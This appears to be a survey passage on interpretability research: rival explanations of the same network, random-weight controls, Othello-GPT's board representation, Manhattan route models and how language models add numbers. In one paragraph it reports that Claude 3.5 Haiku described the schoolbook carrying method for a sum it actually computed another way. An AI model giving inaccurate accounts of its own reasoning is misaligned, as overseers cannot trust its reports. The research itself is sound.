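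Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output each bracket's type and depth in a particular format, the difference fell to 0.24, so the patterns vary much less in some designs.

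A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative as an attention pattern. Wen and colleagues proved that one can delete weights from a large random transformer in two ways, so that the results closely approximate two different smaller transformers but any one chosen matrix is identical in both.

These results show the risk of studying parts in isolation, though Wen and colleagues say the findings don't contradict work on whole circuits. Their theorem suggests that a better measure is how completely matched pairs cancel. Among networks with the fixed first layer, those with more complete cancellation tended to do better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on these strings.

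### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even checking a network's output on every input may not identify the mechanism that produces it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so a single image shows everything such a network does.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. It draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues copied its layout, gave the copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

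Each hidden unit can also be displayed as an image. In the evolved network, these images became left-right symmetrical in an early layer and stayed that way, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the images did not become symmetrical until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

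Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the two halves separately, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

One objection is that the trained network might look orderly in another coordinate system, as the two-neuron adding network does after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates. They also moved all the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. The evolved network still changed in meaningful ways in both tests, while the trained one did not.

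The experiment does not show that gradient descent always produces disorder, and *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it can find well-organized solutions within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm, when given a fixed target image, produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder's visitors had. They suspect that large language models have fractured representations too, but they base this on analogy and on the models' inconsistent answers to similar questions, not on a comparison like the one between the skulls.

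### Methods that find structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible findings for networks with random weights:

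- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence the answer, can still look sensible after someone randomizes the weights.
- Probes can read information from random networks with high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders find features that seem interpretable in untrained transformers. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), automated scores do not separate these features from those of trained models.
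- Circuit searches and causal abstraction can also explain random networks.

Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those networks do compute the gate by some series of steps, so an explanation of them could be correct. Finding non-linear alignments on random Pythia models is a clearer failure, because those models had not learned the task.

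*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple control, which is to run the whole analysis again on networks of the same design with random weights. If $m$ of $n$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+n}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible value is then $1/21$, about 0.048.

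This control changed the results for BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer of the trained model, probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" suggests a negative review. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random versions.

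A third test used a Pythia model and the locations of places around the world. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so this finding held, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

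A random network is one possible comparison, but the right choice depends on the claim. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, comparing each one with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It counted a finding only if its score exceeded 95% of the scores from these comparison networks. Randomly shuffling a physical quantity's values across positions was too weak a test, because every smoothly varying quantity passed, including those that an untrained network would also compute.

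### Explanations as statistical estimates

Rival explanations can remain even when a trained network scores higher than random ones. For example, a trained adding network could outscore random networks on a test that both the Clock and the Pizza pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They would also report the uncertainty and any alternatives that fit equally well.

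In the paper's minimal example, two units, A and B, both copy an input bit $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If the test sets every unit outside the proposed circuit to 0 and checks the output, the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

Setting one unit to 1 while $X$ is 0 does help distinguish the circuits. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1, but the circuit "B alone" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes "A alone" in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every output correctly. Similarly, in the XOR example, normal inputs allowed two readings and swaps eliminated one.

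In a large network, researchers may not know which intervention would separate the remaining candidates. The proposal does not solve this problem, but it would prevent a paper from presenting one of several equally good circuits as the only one.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some explanations that look like rivals are compatible because they describe a network at different levels of detail. The Clock and the Pizza, for instance, are different algorithms that share a broader template. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and type of simplification. Some of their logic formulas are still rewordings of each other, so the number of explanations matters less than whether any of them make different predictions.

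Another reply, a pragmatic one, is that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues defended their method this way when Makelov and colleagues said it created illusions. Physicists also accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but describe different underlying quantities.

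The pragmatic reply works only for the uses someone has tested. In the two-path example, the explanation "A alone" predicts the output perfectly in normal use. But someone who switched off A to disable the behavior would find that nothing changed, because B produces the same output. Controlling a network can therefore require knowing about the rival explanation, even if predicting its output does not.

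The claim that a network implements one true algorithm needs stronger evidence, because tests must rule out every rival explanation. Preferring simpler explanations can reduce the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not narrow them to one in their experiments.

### Learning speed as a test

Another way to tell which algorithm a network uses is to see what it learns easily next. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained 100 small networks to compute $2x+2$. A network could double $x$ and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, and get the same answer for every $x$.

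The two procedures do differ in how easily someone could modify them. To compute $4x+2$, the first needs one change, from doubling to multiplying by 4, while the second also needs a different number to add. To compute $4x+4$, the second needs only one change and the first needs two. The researchers therefore trained each network further on both new functions and recorded which it learned faster. They repeated this with five other pairs, such as $8x+2$ and $8x+8$, and assigned a network to a procedure if at least five of the six pairs favoured it.

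By this test, 13 networks doubled first and 54 added first, while 33 fit neither category. Morrison and colleagues could not reliably recover these categories from the networks' accuracy, activations or weights. In two image-classification experiments with 60 networks each, the method classified 53 networks in one and 56 in the other.

The researchers calculated that random guessing would classify only about 22% of the networks in the first experiment, but they treated the six pairs as independent coin flips. The pairs are very similar, so a network that learns $4x+4$ faster than $4x+2$ for any reason will probably also learn $8x+8$ faster than $8x+2$. Consistent results therefore show that the networks differ in a stable way, but not that they differ in the order of doubling and adding.

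A hand-built network whose parts clearly double $x$ and then add 2 shows a more basic problem. Extra training with ordinary gradient descent gave the classification that matches these steps, but a training rule that also pulled the weights towards each other gave the opposite one. The network had the same weights before the extra training in both cases, so it computed $2x+2$ by the same steps.

Morrison and colleagues consider two responses. One treats the network's parts as the better guide to its algorithm, which would make the second classification an error. The other defines a network's algorithm by what it learns easily, so the algorithm depends partly on the training rule. Learning speed is at best indirect evidence of the steps a network takes with its current weights, but it is more direct evidence of how the network will adapt, which is also what Kumar and colleagues wanted to know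 about their two skulls.

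## What trained language models compute about games, maps and arithmetic

Language models trained to predict the next token also learn to continue a game with legal moves, give directions and add numbers. There are two opposing accounts of how they do this. One is that training finds coherent algorithms, which often use a world model, an internal record of the situation the text describes, such as the position on a game board. The other is that a trained model is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that are each right often enough to be useful and whose mistakes usually cancel out.

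A model that tracks the board should handle an unfamiliar position, while one that relies on a bag of heuristics may fail if the position requires a combination of rules that it never used in training. The clearest evidence about which approach a model has learned comes from small transformers trained on games and street directions, because researchers know the true state at every step.

### Probing for an Othello board

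In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network saw only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% after the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and retrained the network.

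They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. For each square, a probe predicted "black", "white" or "empty". Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong on the network's best layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with a hidden layer might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the need for a hidden layer depended partly on how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares.

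The change of labels matters because colour is not a linear function of ownership. A disc is black if it is black's turn and the disc belongs to the player about to move, or if it is white's turn and the disc belongs to the opponent. Colour therefore depends on both who owns the disc and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives it, as with the four strings that skip-trigrams could not predict. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts even if the network never does.

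Probe accuracy also needs a sensible baseline, since parts of the board are easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

One baseline is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The linear probe for ownership closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so it detected the effects of captures as well as where players had put discs.

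Control tasks check whether the probe itself has learned the task. For example, researchers can give every word a random label and train a probe to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorized them. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) suggest a related test in which researchers replace the network's early layers with a random function and see whether a probe can still recover the same information.

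### Editing the board inside the network

Because a probe can read information that the network never uses, researchers also edit the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe gave a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

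Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. They also found evidence in the weights that the model uses the direction for "empty". A square is no longer empty once someone has played there, and the first-layer attention heads that pass on this information write in almost the opposite direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). This makes it less likely that the edits merely activated a path the model doesn't normally use.

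In language models, this kind of edit is called steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. One of its features was active when a text or picture involved the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but such an extreme setting reveals little about its ordinary role. The Othello edits are a more precise test, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal.

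*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes that these experiments are evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng had concluded more broadly from the Othello work that large language models build world models and in some sense understand the world. In response, the paper argues that the label "world model" does not by itself establish anything beyond what the experiments showed.

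### Local rules in Othello-GPT

These experiments show what Othello-GPT stores, but not how it computes the board. An ordinary program would update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in sequence. An eight-layer transformer cannot make that many sequential updates in a single pass.

OthelloGPT appears to use many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in one of the first layers. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who made the move. This can be wrong, because the move might have captured discs in a column and none in that row. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

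Singh and colleagues then looked for rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. Each tree could apply up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether E2 is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a move legal. The researchers tested them on the 48 squares outside the central 16 by setting the neurons for one line to zero. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different line did. The neurons therefore contribute to the model's predictions in the way their rules describe, but in most positions other mechanisms kept the probability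 from falling that far.

A collection of rules like these could still form an exact algorithm. A move is legal if the square is empty and at least one straight line from it contains one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The 60 squares on which players can move allow 960 such patterns, one for each possible combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network that detected every pattern accurately would follow the rule perfectly. A program can check the patterns one after another in a loop, but a transformer has to check them in parallel, so its version of the algorithm may look like hundreds of unrelated rules.

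Othello-GPT's method for finding legal moves is inexact and seems to change during the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules are enough once most of the board is full. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

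Errors also increase late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Skipped turns may contribute, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the input does not record the pass. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the network's top move is legal in 99.94% of all positions but only 98.67% of those after a pass. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, which no longer separates the two players' moves once someone has passed.

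### Accurate routes without a consistent map

A similar test on street directions gave less reassuring results. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen together.

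Nearly all of the networks' next turns were legal, but legality can be a weak test. The researchers give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and always picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The compression score measures how often a network treats such routes alike. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

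| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression score | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest under altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When 1% of turns were detours, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes would contain a detour. One detour was therefore usually enough to make a route invalid. The probe could still recover the current location from the network's state in 91% of cases, so a readable state guarantees little about behavior.

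Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors in the routes did not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

It is less clear how much an inconsistent map matters. The random-walk network had a compression score of only 50% but completed 97% of its routes when half of the turns were detours. The score counts a continuation as possible if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so unlikely mistakes can lower the score even if they rarely affect the route the network chooses. The networks trained on shortest routes had a more basic problem: they had seen few examples of a driver leaving the best route, so a detour took them outside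 the training distribution.

The Othello networks showed the same contrast. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games. It failed both the consistency tests and the test in which Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves, while the network trained on random games did well on both. The two networks had the same design, so whether a transformer learns a consistent state depends at least partly on its training data.

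The 2024 paper also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 21%, meaning that it often treated two equivalent sets of clues as allowing different further statements. The newest models tested date from 2024, so the result is not evidence about later ones.

### Accurate orbits without a force law

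In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks for world models by training them on new tasks and examining how they generalized. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations. For Othello, they assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. A network that represents games by their board positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often give different labels to games that reach different positions.

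The Othello networks instead tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. This doesn't contradict the evidence that Othello-GPT stores the board. Its original training rewarded legal moves, so they may be the easiest property to reuse.

The main experiment concerned planets. A transformer trained on simulated orbits accurately predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

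$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2},$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

Part of the failure is unsurprising. A planet's acceleration is $F/m = GM/r^2$, so its own mass has almost no effect on its path, and a network that predicts positions has little reason to estimate it. But the direction of the force, and how it weakens with distance, can be worked out from the path. If $x_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are positions at short, equal intervals $\Delta t$, the acceleration is approximately

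$$\frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

Very accurate predictions of position therefore imply roughly the right accelerations, even if the network never represents a force. The network lacked a form of this information that it could readily apply to the new task. Like the test of learning speed in the previous section, this result is stronger evidence about how the network adapts than about the steps it uses to predict orbits.

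*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) leaves open why the transformer failed, since it was as large as GPT-2 and was trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. The comparison in the title fits because Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes before Newton explained them with a force, so accurate prediction does not require Newton's explanation.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers have examined the internals of pretrained language models to learn how they do arithmetic, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In the experiments below, models answered short sums in a single pass, without writing out any steps. The models date from 2021 to 2024, so the results describe how those models calculate, not how well current models do.

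In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced most of the arithmetic accuracy of GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models to a small share of their neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the logits of matching answers. For example, one neuron might raise the logits of answers in the nineties and another those of answers ending in 5. Neither computes the sum, but together they are enough to pick out 95 as the answer to 36 + 59. The researchers concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".

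Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activations for a number $n$ are close to a combination of $n$ itself and the waves

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls this a helix representation. It proposes that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. On the circle for $T = 10$, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°. To add 36 and 59, the model would add their angles on this circle, 216° and 324°. The result is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the angle of any number ending in 5. On the circle for $T = 100$, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their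 sum of 342° is the angle of 95.

The two descriptions can be true of the same network. Suppose a neuron receives the wave for $T = 10$ and computes

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi (n-5)}{10} - 0.9\Bigr).$$

The neuron is active only when $n$ ends in 5, because the cosine for numbers ending in 4 or 6 is 0.81, which is too low to activate it. Someone who studied only this neuron would find a narrow rule about last digits and miss the helix in the layer as a whole. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish exactly how the models combine two helices into a third, and neurons with narrow rules might contribute. The helix by itself does not prove that the models multiply sines and cosines, just as finding circular embeddings was not enough to tell whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza.

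In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the answer, and the other computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together, these determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit. For instance, if the estimate is "between 88 and 97" and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The two paths resemble the slow and fast parts of a helix, as well as the neurons for ranges and last digits.

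When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their analysis found no sign that the model had used this method. The model could have learned the explanation from text about arithmetic and the calculation from having to predict answers, so its account is poor evidence of how it calculates. The absence of a separate carrying step would also fit the earlier finding that an apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B was probably an artefact of the search.

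### What counts as a world model

Some of the disagreement about world models comes from different definitions. Under the Manhattan study's behavioral definition, a model has recovered the map if it accepts exactly the valid routes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what is inside the network. They do not think it helpful to say that a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of move sequences has a model of the game.

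In their definition, $w$ is the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ is the data the network receives and $f_1$ is the computation up to some layer. That layer contains a world model if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, satisfies

$$g\bigl(f_1(\alpha(w))\bigr) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is an understandable summary of the world. In Othello, $w$ is the game so far, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves and $\varphi(w)$ is the board. Approximate equality is enough.

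Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute $\varphi(w)$ from the input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The set of occupied squares fails the first condition because a linear function of the move list can compute it, but the ownership of each disc passes. In the orbit experiment, a planet's velocity would also fail it, since velocity is roughly the difference between two successive positions in the input.

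By this definition, Othello-GPT has a causal world model even though it also uses shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect world models in general-purpose systems to be local, affecting the output only for some kinds of input. Their definition covers only the current state, so a network can meet it without simulating what would happen after an action. Many people use "world model" to mean that kind of simulation, which a driver needs after a wrong turn.

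### Program search and heuristics

The most ambitious version of the view that networks learn algorithms is that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. One argument for this view starts from the fact that networks succeed on real tasks. Fitting an arbitrary function of many inputs takes an exponentially large network, like the lookup table for parity with $2^{99}$ units, so real tasks must have some structure that makes them easier. A short program is one such structure. Any circuit of simple logic gates can be turned into a network of similar size, so a task with an efficient program also has a reasonably small network. Training can find such solutions, as when networks replace memorized sums with a general method for modular addition.

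Supporters also answer the evidence for heuristics by arguing that a program can look like a jumble when someone examines it at the wrong level. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running video games. They could see which transistors each game needed but not how the processor worked, even though it was certainly running programs. The 960 patterns in Othello are a smaller example, since a two-line loop could generate all of them.

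This reply could be used to defend any network, because every network computes its output in a finite series of steps. Calling those steps a program adds nothing unless the program is much shorter than the network and predicts its behavior on new inputs. In Othello, the claim can be tested by checking whether the network represents the board's squares by a common scheme. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports structure of this sort. Ordinary linear probes have an unrelated direction for each combination of square and owner, whereas the paper's probes represent squares and owners as separate concepts. The Manhattan networks fail a comparable test, because no single street map generates their routes.

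Some of the broadest evidence that language models use heuristics comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which covered more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The study compared the probability a model gave each word with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training data, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. Together, these quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the probabilities.

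This result describes a model's outputs but doesn't show how the model computes them. Word sequences reflect grammar, facts and everything else that shapes what people write, so a model that tracked those things would also produce probabilities that correlate with word counts. An average over mostly ordinary words also gives little weight to the few that depend on a calculation or a chain of reasoning.

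Futrell and Mahowald argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics. One of their examples is turning statements into questions, which requires finding the main verb of a sentence. Early recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order. Later models, trained on the same data with a different objective, learned the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure. A heuristic found in one model may therefore come from its training method rather than from a general limit on learning from text.

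There is evidence that one chess network computes something closer to a classical algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that was then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that it represents the best moves later in the game and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. A network that only recognized patterns on the current board would not need them. Leela could still rely on pattern recognition in other positions.

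To describe such mixtures, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding: having a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge; tracking facts about the state of the world, such as the position of the discs; and grasping a principle that connects many facts, such as a general method for addition. They argue that a language model can have all three alongside memorized text and shallow rules. On their account, the useful question is which mechanism handles a particular task. The answer affects how far people can trust a model, because a model that has a sophisticated mechanism may not use it on the next input.
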